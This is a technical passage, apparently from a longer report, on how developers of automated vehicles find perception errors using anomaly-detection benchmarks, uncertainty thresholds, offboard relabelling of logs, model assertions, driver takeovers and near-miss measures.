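Researchers test out-of-distribution scores on photographs of roads with tyres, stones, animals or odd vehicles. They usually report the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall, which is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the pixels on unexpected objects. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best current results. Its method estimates how probable each image feature is under the known classes and averages the scores over whole segments, so an object gets one score. UNO, an earlier method, serves as a comparison.

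| Benchmark | SAFe | UNO |
|---|---|---|
| ObstacleTrack (small obstacles on the road) | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| AnomalyTrack (larger objects anywhere) | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| ISSU road anomalies, models trained on another dataset | 17–20% | 92–93% |
| PANIC | 23.4% | not reported |

Detecting small obstacles on a plain road surface is close to solved on this measure, but detecting objects in varied surroundings is not. UNO has the lower rate on AnomalyTrack but nearly useless scores on ISSU, so a good rank on one benchmark does not reliably predict performance on another. AnomalyTrack is also small, with 110 images, 100 of them for testing, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025).

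De Martino and colleagues show that benchmark results depend heavily on which pixels are evaluated. The Lost and Found benchmark normally evaluates only the road area, where PixOOD had a false-positive rate of 1.81 percent. When they evaluated the same 1,203 frames in full, the rate rose to 70.49 percent, because buildings, vegetation and other things beside the road also produced high scores. A developer can restrict the search to the road, but then needs another method to find a pedestrian about to step off the pavement.

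None of these benchmarks can measure false-alarm rates as low as a fleet needs. The earlier example allowed one false clip per 1,000 miles, which is one false alarm in 120,000 frames for a car that drives at 30 mph and scores one frame per second. If a method raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary images, we can conclude only that its false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent.

Computing time also limits where a score can run. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, so it suits a server. Scoring one frame per second of the 30,000 half-minute clips in that example would keep about 80 such cards busy around the clock. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD at 75 frames per second on an embedded computer, which is fast enough for a car, but on images 640 pixels wide. Their road results come from images 2,048 pixels wide, where a distant tyre covers about ten times as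 many pixels.

### A threshold that works in clear weather

An uncertainty score can trigger uploads only after someone sets a threshold, and a threshold chosen in one condition may not suit another. Patel and Jung (October 2026) tested this on lidar detectors in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They trained ensembles of four networks on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and merged the boxes that at least three networks agreed on. They used two uncertainty indicators. One rises when the networks disagree about a car's position and size, and the other rises when the networks are less confident that a car is there.

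The study set thresholds for accepting detections so that the share of wrong ones among those accepted, averaged over frames, stayed within a limit. It then applied thresholds from near cars to far cars, from clear weather to rain, and from one dataset to the other, without adjusting them. With a 10 percent limit, which the study used only for exploration, the share of wrong detections exceeded the limit on far cars and in rain. This happened for at least one indicator and in at least four of five random splits of the data.

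In rain, the confidence indicator separated wrong detections from correct ones as well as before. Separation is usually measured as the chance that a random wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a random correct one, and this went from 0.844 to 0.856. But the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9 to 17 percent, partly because the detector made more errors in rain. An upload trigger for uncertain detections would leave these accepted errors on the car, and a developer who checked only the separation would not notice the increase.

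The thresholds that still met the stricter 1 percent limit after a transfer kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. An upload trigger set at any of these thresholds would flag most of the correctly detected cars.

The evidence is thinner than the number of frames suggests, as Patel and Jung point out. Frames half a second apart show nearly the same scene, so they repeated the analysis with each recording counted once. Only 5 of 240 comparisons then gave a definite answer, and none showed a threshold failing. Even with no accepted error at all, the number of independent recordings *n* needed to show that a limit *α* holds, with error probability *δ*, is at least

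*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

With a limit of 1 percent and an error probability of 5 percent, just choosing the threshold requires 299 recordings per condition. The nuScenes validation set has only 24 daytime recordings in rain. They also differ from the clear recordings in place and traffic, so the study cannot attribute the change to rain alone.

### The confident error

When a detector misses an object, there is no detection to carry an uncertainty score. In Patel and Jung's study, 14 percent of the 14,385 annotated cars in KITTI and 60 percent of the 65,465 in nuScenes matched no detection. Some of these cars may have had a badly placed box nearby with its own score, but a search through uncertain detections would miss the rest. The rates are weak evidence about production systems, because the count includes very distant and hidden cars and the nuScenes networks had only about half the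 usual training.

The merging rule caused some of these misses. It starts from the first network's boxes, so it drops any car that network missed, even if the other three found it. Such cars are very useful for a search because only some of the networks detected them. Developers can recover them with little effort by logging the boxes that the merging step discards.

One response to the confident error is to score every region of the image, whether or not the detector reports an object there, as Haussmann and colleagues did with their probability maps. Suppose the detector gives the backlit trailer a probability of 0.3 and reports only objects above 0.5. No box appears, but the entropy at that position is 0.88 bits, enough to flag the frame. If the probability is 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and the position looks like empty road. Region scores can therefore flag a missed object when the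 detector was uncertain about it, but not when the detector was confident that nothing was there. In NVIDIA's comparison, a detector trained on frames chosen by region scores was nearly as good as one trained on frames chosen by box scores, with a third fewer objects to label, but nobody counted how many missed objects each kind of score had found.

Out-of-distribution scores can catch scenes that the detector's uncertainty misses, because they do not depend on the detector's output. They work well for unknown kinds of objects, such as a fallen ladder. The backlit trailer is harder because it belongs to a known class and looks unusual only because of the light. If its washed-out side resembles sky, PixOOD's formula rates the patch as typical sky, and the anomaly score stays low.

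A step that Delić and colleagues added to reduce false alarms could make this worse. It sets the score to the image's minimum wherever a separate segmentation model detects road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On one validation set the step cut the false-positive rate from 7.7 to 5.8 percent, but on Lost and Found images it raised the rate from 6.7 to 11.0 percent. The step may have hidden some real obstacles there, which would raise the rate because the threshold must then fall to reach 95 percent recall. Delić and colleagues accept the increase as a trade-off for better average precision and do not examine its cause.

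Vision-language models are trained on huge numbers of captioned images, which show far more kinds of object than any driving dataset. So far this has not clearly improved scores. VL4AD, which compares image regions with written descriptions, has a higher false-positive rate than SAFe on ObstacleTrack (0.6 versus 0.04 percent) and a lower one on AnomalyTrack (3.3 versus 4.1 percent). *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 2.89 percent on AnomalyTrack without retraining, about the same as an earlier method that also needed none. As Delić and colleagues note, VL4AD also relies on a hand-written list of concepts, which brings back the problem of naming the unknown in advance.

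The remaining option is to compare the detector's output with a source that does not share its weakness. A map records fixed objects, so it can reveal a traffic light that the detector confidently missed, but not a trailer that stopped a minute ago. Checking for disagreement between sensors, as described earlier, can work even if the camera model is 99 percent sure, and lidar suits this check because it supplies its own light. Comparing camera with lidar addresses confident errors more directly than any uncertainty score, but it requires cars that carry lidar, and lidar also performs worse in some conditions. In Patel and Jung's data, 42 percent of the lidar detections were wrong in rain, against 33 percent in clear weather. There are also still few measurements of how many missed objects the comparison would find, and de Martino and colleagues leave anomaly scoring that combines camera and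 lidar to future work.

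## How does relabelling the logs afterwards expose what the car missed?

Besides comparing a car's camera with its lidar, developers can check the car's perception by running a larger perception model on the recording after the drive, which engineers call offboard processing. This produces offboard labels, which give each object a box, a class and a position in every frame. Developers compare these labels with the objects that the car reported during the drive. The differences may be perception errors, including objects that the car's detector missed with high confidence.

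### Why hindsight helps

In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the system they built at Waymo, a robotaxi developer, which later work takes as its starting point. They scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a vehicle as found only if the volume shared by the predicted and labelled boxes was at least 70% of the boxes' combined volume.

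Some of the gain comes simply from having more computing time. A car has to finish processing each lidar scan before the next one arrives, a tenth of a second later in Waymo's data, but a server can take minutes. Enlarging the network raised average precision by 3.1 points, and running it on ten rotated copies of the scene and merging the results added 3.4. Giving the network five scans instead of one added only 1.7.

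The rest comes from following each object through the whole recording, including the frames after the moment of interest. This raised average precision from 79.7 to 84.5. As a car passes a parked van, its lidar measures the van's rear, then its side, then its front. The complete shape shows where the van must have been in the first frame. For stationary vehicles, the share of accurate boxes was 67 percent with one scan, 74 percent with four earlier scans added and 82 percent with the whole track.

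Suppose the driver stops ten metres behind the backlit trailer. At that distance the trailer blocks the sun and fills the image, so an offboard camera model probably detects it. Because the trailer is stationary, the software can place the same box in all the earlier frames, which shows that the car drove towards the trailer for several seconds without reporting it. If the driver had instead turned off at an exit 80 metres before the trailer, the glare might have lasted to the end of the clip, and the offboard model might have missed the trailer too.

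### From detections to a list of errors

The offboard software detects objects in every frame, links each object's detections into a track, and refines the boxes using all the views in that track. Qi and colleagues stopped there, but *Once Detected, Never Lost* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added a step that matters more for finding missed objects. Its system, CTRL, uses a simple motion model to extend each track forwards and backwards in time, on the principle that an object must have existed before it was first detected. A second network then adjusts the added boxes and gives each a confidence score.

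They counted how many of about 1.03 million labelled vehicles and 0.45 million labelled pedestrians in Waymo's public data had no predicted box overlapping them at all:

| Stage | Vehicles missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that also uses later frames | 2.05% | 2.21% |
| Boxes refined along each track | 2.00% | 2.20% |
| Tracks also extended forwards | 0.87% | 0.82% |
| Tracks extended in both directions | 0.48% | 0.53% |

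Refinement made the boxes more accurate but found almost no new objects, while extension removed about three quarters of the misses. Any overlap counted as a detection, which makes these results look better than they would under a stricter criterion. Half of the vehicles and pedestrians that CTRL still missed had fewer than five lidar points on them. Most of the tracks with many misses lasted under 2.5 seconds, and a child who runs out between parked cars may be visible for even less time.

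CTRL is also faster. It processes a 20-second recording in 46 seconds, while the older Waymo system takes 928. If the 30,000 half-minute clips a day in the earlier example contained lidar data, processing one day's clips would take 24 days of machine time with CTRL and 483 with the Waymo system.

The newest comparison isolates the effect of hindsight more clearly. *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026), a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm, first runs a tracker that uses only past frames, as a car must, then revises the tracks using the whole recording. On the KITTI benchmark, the complete system missed 578 cars, while the published onboard tracker it extends missed 1,252. The revision reduced breaks in tracks from 391 after the system's own onboard stage to 61.

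On Waymo's data the improvement was much smaller. The share of missed objects fell from 18.0 percent with the onboard tracker to 17.4 percent, and DetZero, an offboard detector that learns from whole sequences, reached 17.2 percent. These rates are far higher than CTRL's 0.48 percent largely because Waymo's benchmark accepts only boxes that fit closely. Ahuja and colleagues point out that refinement cannot add detections missing from its input.

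Extending tracks and filling gaps can also create objects that were never there, and each of these would look like a miss by the car. CTRL produced about 8,100 confident vehicle boxes that matched no label closely enough, roughly half as many as the 16,300 missed vehicles it recovered. MotionSync discards a filled gap if the object would have had to accelerate implausibly hard. It also checks each track against the class that another network assigns to the lidar points inside its boxes. This removes "ghost" tracks on walls or poles, which are steady enough to pass any test based on motion.

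The software finally matches the offboard tracks with the car's own output and sorts the differences:

| Error | Offboard label | What the car reported |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | An object | Nothing at any time |
| Late | An object visible from the start | The same object, but only from a later frame |
| Misclassified | A cyclist | A pedestrian in the same place |
| Misplaced | A car in the next lane | The same car, partly in the car's own lane |
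| Phantom | Nothing | An object |

Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022) describes a similar comparison at another robotaxi developer. The matching rule affects the result. If the car places a 4.5-metre vehicle one metre too far ahead, its box and the relabelled box have an intersection over union of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would record one missed vehicle and one phantom instead of a single misplaced vehicle. A developer can avoid this by first matching whole tracks with a loose threshold, then measuring the position error.

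### A pedestrian detected 2.8 seconds late

A car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) first reports a pedestrian at 28 metres. The offboard software extends the pedestrian's track back to 70 metres. If the pedestrian was standing still, the car took 2.8 seconds, or 28 scans at ten per second, to cover the 42 metres in between.

This delay would not have caused a collision. With the half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking assumed for the trailer, the car needs about 24 metres to stop. At 90 km/h it would need 57 metres, and the same late detection would lead to a crash. The clip is therefore worth keeping even though the driver may not have noticed anything.

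However, 2.8 seconds is the longest the delay could have been. The extended track shows where the pedestrian probably was, but a parked van may have hidden them until the car was 35 metres away, in which case the detection came about half a second late. Fan and colleagues delete boxes that contain no lidar points, because human labellers do not label such objects either. A developer could measure the delay from the moment at least five lidar points fall on the pedestrian. Extending the track backwards can also introduce errors. If the pedestrian had just stepped out of a parked car, the software would place a person on the road before anyone was there.

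### Rules that need no labels

Some errors, such as the flickering detections described earlier, can be found in the car's own output without a larger model. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) proposed checking for them with short programs called model assertions. Each assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how likely an error is. To test each assertion below, they examined 50 randomly chosen cases that it had flagged.

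| Rule | Flagged cases with a real model error |
|---|---|
| An object should not vanish and reappear within a short time | 96% |
| An object should not appear only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes should not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Lidar and camera detections should agree | 98% |

All the rules took fewer than 60 lines of code, and some of the errors they found had confidence scores in the 94th percentile, so a search for uncertain detections would have missed them. But Kang and colleagues tested the first two rules on video from a street camera, not on the nuScenes driving data, which has only two labelled frames per second, too few to show flickering. The table gives only the rules' precision, and their recall is unknown.

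Someone also has to think of each rule and decide how to rank the cases it flags. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, replaced hand-set scores with statistics learned from existing labels. Their system, Fixy, learns how common each box volume and speed is for each class of object. It then scores a track by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods *p*ᵢ over its *n* measurements:

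score = (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

In their example, a model detects a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and a speed of 2 m/s. The likelihoods of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, so the score is −1.17. If the second box's volume were unusual, with a likelihood of 0.01, the score would fall to −2.39.

Fixy searched for objects that human labellers had missed by ranking the tracks that a model had detected and no person had labelled, most plausible first. Among the ten top-ranked candidates, 69 percent were real omissions in a public dataset from Lyft and 76 percent in an internal dataset, compared with 39 and 71 percent for the best hand-written rule. In one carefully checked 15-second scene, Fixy found 18 of 24 missing tracks. These figures come from scenes already known to contain errors, so precision on ordinary recordings would be lower.

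Kang and colleagues reversed the ranking to find errors in a model's own predictions, putting implausible tracks first. After they had removed the errors that the hand-written rules could find, 82 percent of Fixy's top ten were real errors, compared with 42 percent for a search based on uncertainty. The model had been up to 95 percent confident in some of these errors.

A developer could find a car's misses with the first kind of search by replacing the human labels with the car's detections, although Kang and colleagues did not test this. The ranking would favour ordinary objects, so Fixy would rank an overturned caravan low among the probable misses because of its unusual shape. If the car did detect the caravan, the reversed search might flag the correct detection as an error. Reviewing some low-ranked tracks therefore makes sense when searching for conditions nobody has listed. Fixy also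 ignores tracks of one or two detections.

### Blind spots that both models share

An offboard model and the car's own model can share weaknesses, as two versions of the driving software can, because both usually process the same sensor data and developers often train them on the same labels. Published offboard systems generally start from a detector trained on human labels from the same kind of data, according to *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026). An exception it describes, MS3D++, combines detectors trained on other datasets, which should reduce the weaknesses it shares with the car's model.

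Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured shared errors in a more favourable case, where the two detectors use different sensors. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes and recorded which detectors found each object. The counts let us calculate how often both detectors would miss an object if their errors were independent, and what share of the camera detector's misses the lidar detector could reveal.

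| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Camera misses found by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 24% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 42% |

At every distance, the lidar and camera detectors missed the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent, and nearly twice as often within 10 metres. Overall, using this lidar detector to find the camera detector's misses would leave 58 percent of them undiscovered. The gap is widest at long range, where a fast car most needs early detection.

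A good offboard system would have lower rates, because it would link and extend tracks, which Cao and colleagues did not do, and would use stronger detectors, which miss fewer objects together. Many of the shared misses have a physical cause. Both detectors missed 91 percent of the objects that were more than 50 metres away and had fewer than five lidar points. The researchers did not record light or weather for each object, so the study cannot show whether glare or rain makes the detectors fail together.

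Shared errors are probably more common when both models use the same camera images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) offers some support for this. It found correlated errors in small networks that classified three-dimensional digits from different directions, although its results do not transfer directly to cameras and lidar. None of these studies measures how many of an onboard detector's errors an offboard model repeats, which a developer would need to know.

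### Reference vehicles and human audits

A developer whose customer cars carry only cameras can fit lidar to a few reference cars and use their recordings to check the camera software. The lidar should detect the backlit trailer despite the glare. But the reference cars cover far fewer miles than the customer cars, so they rarely encounter uncommon conditions. A hundred reference cars that each drive 200 miles a day would encounter a condition that occurs once per million miles only every 50 days. The million customer cars in the earlier example would encounter it 30 times a day, but without lidar.

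When something blocks the car's view, a different viewpoint helps. Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026), in *Drones as Annotators*, combine a drone's video with lidar data from the ground. The drone can track vehicles that are hidden from the car behind other vehicles, and the lidar supplies their exact dimensions. *Automatic generation of ground truth for the evaluation of obstacle detection* (2018) describes research vehicles that serve as reference objects for one another, so nobody has to label them by hand. This avoids shared perception errors for those vehicles but gives no information about other objects, such as a tyre on the road.

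People can find errors that both models share, but they also make mistakes. Qi and colleagues found that three experienced labellers, who each relabelled five of Waymo's recordings, had an average precision of 86.5, against 85.4 for the offboard system. Fan and colleagues had annotators carefully relabel 1,000 difficult vehicles, and CTRL's boxes agreed with the new labels better than Waymo's official labels did. In the Lyft data, Kang and colleagues found omissions in 32 of 46 scenes that a professional vendor had labelled. Fixy also found a nearby motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that both a vendor and an internal audit had missed.

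An audit finds fewer missed objects if the auditors start from the offboard labels. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an industry study, lists over-reliance on automatic pre-labelling among the causes of inaccurate labels. A person who checks existing boxes may correct their positions but overlook an object that has no box. To measure how often both models miss the same object, auditors should therefore label a random sample of recordings without seeing either model's output. If both models miss one object in 200, labelling 10,000 objects would reveal about 50 such misses. A condition that occurs once per million miles would almost certainly not appear in the sample.

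## What does a driver's takeover say about perception?

Offboard models and human auditors can work only with what the sensors recorded. A driver sees the road directly, so a takeover, when a person takes control from a driving system, can expose an error that every perception model shares. But drivers take over for many reasons, most of them unrelated to perception. Engineers therefore treat a takeover as a noisy label, because it suggests that something may have gone wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

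### Why drivers take over

| Cause | Invented example | What the log may show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | The car does not report the backlit trailer | Offboard labels include an object missing from the car's list |
| Poor plan | The car reports the trailer but brakes too late | Both lists include the trailer |
| Discomfort | The car takes a bend faster than the driver likes | Normal driving |
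| Courtesy | The driver slows to let a bus pull out | A bus waiting at the kerb |
| Change of route | The driver decides to stop for fuel | A turn signal and an exit |
| Precaution | The driver takes over before roadworks | No error yet |
| Test protocol | A test driver reaches the end of the planned route | An entry in the test schedule |
| The system's own request | The car asks for help in heavy rain | An alert before the takeover |

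Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both Level 2 systems. Some switched the system off for reasons an engineer might not expect, such as embarrassment at how it behaved in front of other drivers, being in a hurry, or enjoying driving. Since the interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91 percent were men, the study shows which causes exist but not how common each one is.

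In a study at Porsche, *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024), 17 employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but not their steering (Level 1). The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes on average, and recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. The shares below give each driver equal weight.

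| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference, usually about speed | 53.7% |
| Traffic situations outside the system's design | 27.7% |
| Wrong information about the vehicle ahead | 7.0% |
| Wrong speed limit or other map data | 5.3% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Undetected vehicles accounted for nearly half of the 7.0 percent, or about 3 percent of all interventions. In most of the rest, the system was following the wrong vehicle, such as one parked at the roadside or one that had already left the lane. The drivers reported these causes themselves, and a driver who feels that the car is not slowing down may be unable to tell whether the system missed a vehicle or detected it but planned badly.

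Level 2 data look similar. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) published 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers, recorded with software based on the open-source driving system openpilot. In 60 percent of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a traffic light or sign. They also reviewed 749 clips that showed signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 97 of these (13 percent), a vehicle visible in the lane ahead was missing from the log, appeared in it late or did not match the video.

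Even these 97 cases are not confirmed perception errors. In about two thirds of the whole collection, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot was only recording. The recordings do not show which vehicle the factory system was tracking, so Wang and Zhou do not attribute the mismatch to any component.

### Errors without a takeover

Many perception errors cause no takeover because they pose no danger, as with the trailer on the hard shoulder. Others go unnoticed. If the car ahead brakes for the queue, the assisted car brakes behind it, and the driver has no reason to suspect that the software missed the trailer at the end of the queue. A cautious driver can also hide an error by taking over before it affects the car. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees took over early wherever they did not trust the system.

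When a car brakes for a phantom object, the driver may press the accelerator. Wang and Zhou point out that this switches the system off in some cars and only overrides it in others. An upload trigger that fires only when the system switches off would miss the overrides.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with 1,000 takeovers and 500 perception errors, and 50 of the takeovers follow a perception error.

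| | Perception error | No perception error |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 50 | 950 |
| No takeover | 450 | The rest of the driving |

Takeovers detect perception errors with a precision of 5 percent (50 of 1,000) and a recall of 10 percent (50 of 500). This is still far better than picking clips at random. A half-minute clip covers half a mile at 60 mph, so about one random clip in 4,000 would show an error, compared with one takeover clip in 20.

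The Porsche figure of 7 percent for wrong information about the vehicle ahead is close to the invented precision. There is no comparable figure for recall, because nobody counted the errors after which drivers did not take over.

Developers can raise precision by filtering takeovers. If rules that recognise turns, lane changes and stops remove 600 of the 950 unrelated takeovers and 5 of the 50 caused by perception errors, precision rises to 11 percent and recall falls to 9 percent. Filtering saves reviewers time but can't recover the 450 errors that led to no takeover. Those errors probably differ in kind from the 50, since drivers react to what affects them. A developer who ranked conditions by takeovers alone would underrate any condition that mostly hides objects beside the road.

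### Asking the driver

The simplest way to learn the cause of a takeover is to ask the driver. Schwager and colleagues told drivers to state what they did, in what situation, why, and what they had wanted the car to do. Test drivers can answer such questions as part of their job, but owners have less patience for them. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*, an update in late April 2026 required drivers to give a reason after every takeover from FSD. The prompt stays on the screen until the driver chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note.

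Several owners told the site that they tap any option to clear the screen, and an empty voice note also clears it. None of the four options is specifically about perception, and a driver might choose "Critical" both for a missed trailer and for a dangerous lane change. Tesla also replaced "Other" with "Navigation" soon after launch, so analysts need to know which version each driver was using.

Spoken explanations give more detail, but someone has to sort them into categories. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses a language model for this. The model takes the driver's explanation and the differences between the driver's path and the machine's, and marks which features of the driving the explanation refers to. This helps identify what the driver wanted, but the driver still can't report what was in the software's object list.

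### Replaying what the software would have done

Once the driver brakes, the recording no longer shows how the software would have handled the scene. Waymo estimates this with counterfactual replay, a simulation of the next few seconds as if nobody had intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers load the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and run the driving software from there.
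2. They check whether the simulated car overlaps at any time with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, because the real person was responding to the human operator's driving.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

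Waymo applied this method to 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. Replay produced 29 contacts, and more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in replay. These figures imply more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Outsiders can't check the result, because the driving software and the models of human behaviour belong to Waymo. The behaviour models produce a single response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary.

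A search that keeps only clips where the replay ends in contact will miss some perception errors. Suppose the driver brakes 80 metres before the backlit trailer at 90 km/h, and in the replay the detector first reports the trailer at 60 metres. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the car stops about three metres short, even though the detector reported the trailer at least 20 metres later than the driver saw it. If the detector first reports the trailer at 45 metres, the car hits the trailer at about 47 km/h. Both clips show the same weakness, so a search should keep both. Waymo also looks for near misses in its replays.

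As in shadow mode, images recorded while the real car was slowing down may also flatter the detector.

Waymo keeps each event as a test for later software. But for the published figures, it reran the version driving at the time, because engineers had already used these takeovers to improve newer versions.

### Deciding which takeovers count

Offboard labels can show whether the car missed an object just before a takeover. But cars miss objects often enough that the miss may be a coincidence. Engineers can check by adding the missing object to the car's list of detected objects and rerunning the planner. If the planner now brakes, the miss probably explains the takeover. Otherwise, the plan was probably poor regardless of the miss.

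Cases that remain unclear go to human reviewers, who don't always agree. Wang and Zhou had 325 clips labelled a second time by someone who could not see the first label. The two labels matched in 79.4 percent of clips. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.53 implies that chance alone would produce about 56 percent agreement. The reviewers only had to say what the driver was doing, such as turning or following a lane, which is usually visible in the video. Agreement on whether a perception error caused the takeover would probably be lower.

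Studies of related judgements also found disagreement. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable manoeuvres in 1,768 driving scenes, and their lists were identical in 78.5 percent. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) compared three labellers' judgements with rules that classify automatic emergency braking events as true or false. For events that the rules classed as true, the most critical labeller "somewhat disagreed" in 19.4 percent of cases, but the median rating was that low in only 2.8 percent. A team that relies on one reviewer per clip may therefore keep or discard many clips because of that reviewer's opinion.

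Classifiers that assign causes automatically should be compared with a suitable baseline. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) tested language models on police descriptions of crashes. Always guessing the most common code matched the official records more often than any model did, and simple keyword rules did about as well as the best model after correction for chance. Accuracy alone would be very misleading for takeovers. In the invented example, a program that always answers "not perception" is right 95 percent of the time but finds no perception errors. None of these studies measures how accurately a program can identify takeovers caused by perception errors.

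Wang and Zhou also used the car's motion to predict takeovers. They fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after takeovers, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the second before each moment of assisted driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the simulated driver would have. But this measure barely improved the predictions. The chance of ranking a moment just before a takeover above another moment rose from 75.6 to 76.5 percent. The measure also can't distinguish a missed vehicle from a late braking plan, because the car fails to brake in both cases.

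### Safety drivers, owners and remote staff

Waymo trains its operators to monitor the system, and they don't have to navigate or steer while it drives. A company can question its operators after a drive and set rules for when they should intervene. Those rules favour caution, so many takeovers come before any error, and only a tiny fraction concern safety, according to Schwall and colleagues. The statistics that companies reported to California covered fewer takeovers because the state defined a disengagement more narrowly than Waymo did.

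Owners supply far more driving. Electrek puts FSD's total at 10 billion miles, over a thousand times the Waymo mileage above. But owners' attention varies, and some change their habits as they learn where the system fails. Their preferences also differ widely. In the Porsche study, six of the 17 drivers accounted for more than 80 percent of the interventions made to brake later for a lower speed limit. Fifty takeovers at the same bend may come from one commuter, so developers should count how many different drivers took over there.

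A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. When its software can't proceed or is unsure how to, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who usually gives advice without driving the car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that it records these sessions and reviews them to improve its product. It gave an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might request help.

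The software makes these requests only when it detects that it is having difficulty, so, like uncertainty scores, they don't reveal confident errors. A remote agent is also unlikely to step in without a request. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise's remote staff responded only to requests from the cars and did not continuously watch them drive.

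A remote agent's answer to a car's request for help can also serve as a label for the scene, but it may be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Markey's office, cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their agents step in, so outsiders can't estimate how many requests follow a perception error.

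A company that removes its safety drivers loses the takeovers that exposed confident errors. It then has to look for those errors in offboard labels, passenger complaints, and cases where other road users brake or swerve because the car did not detect them.

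## Can near misses reveal perception failures before a crash does?

Even when nobody takes over, a car's motion can show that it nearly hit something. Engineers look for these near misses with surrogate safety measures, which are numbers computed from motion that stand in for crash risk when no crash occurred. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, distinguishes everyday interactions from conflicts, in which two road users approach a collision. Near misses are the conflicts severe enough to deserve a closer look, and analysts usually identify them by setting a threshold on one of the measures.

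### Four measures and a worked example

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. For a car that follows a slower one in the same lane, with gap *d* and speeds *v*₁ (behind) and *v*₂ (ahead), it is

TTC = *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Required deceleration is the constant braking with which the car behind just avoids contact:

*a* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / (2*d*)

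Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 25 metres behind one at 10 m/s. The time to collision (TTC) is 2.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 2 m/s². Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common TTC threshold, so a search using that threshold would not flag this moment. If both cars hold their speed for another second, the gap shrinks to 15 metres, TTC falls to 1.5 seconds and the required deceleration rises to 3.3 m/s².

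Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. If the first road user leaves the shared patch of road at time *t*₁ and the second enters it at *t*₂, then

PET = *t*₂ − *t*₁

A pedestrian who steps out of a car's path 0.8 seconds before the car passes has a post-encroachment time (PET) of 0.8 seconds, even if the two were never on a collision course and time to collision (TTC) was undefined. Salah and colleagues point out that the observed PET is known only after the encounter is over, so the car can't use it as a warning. Developers can still use it to search stored recordings.

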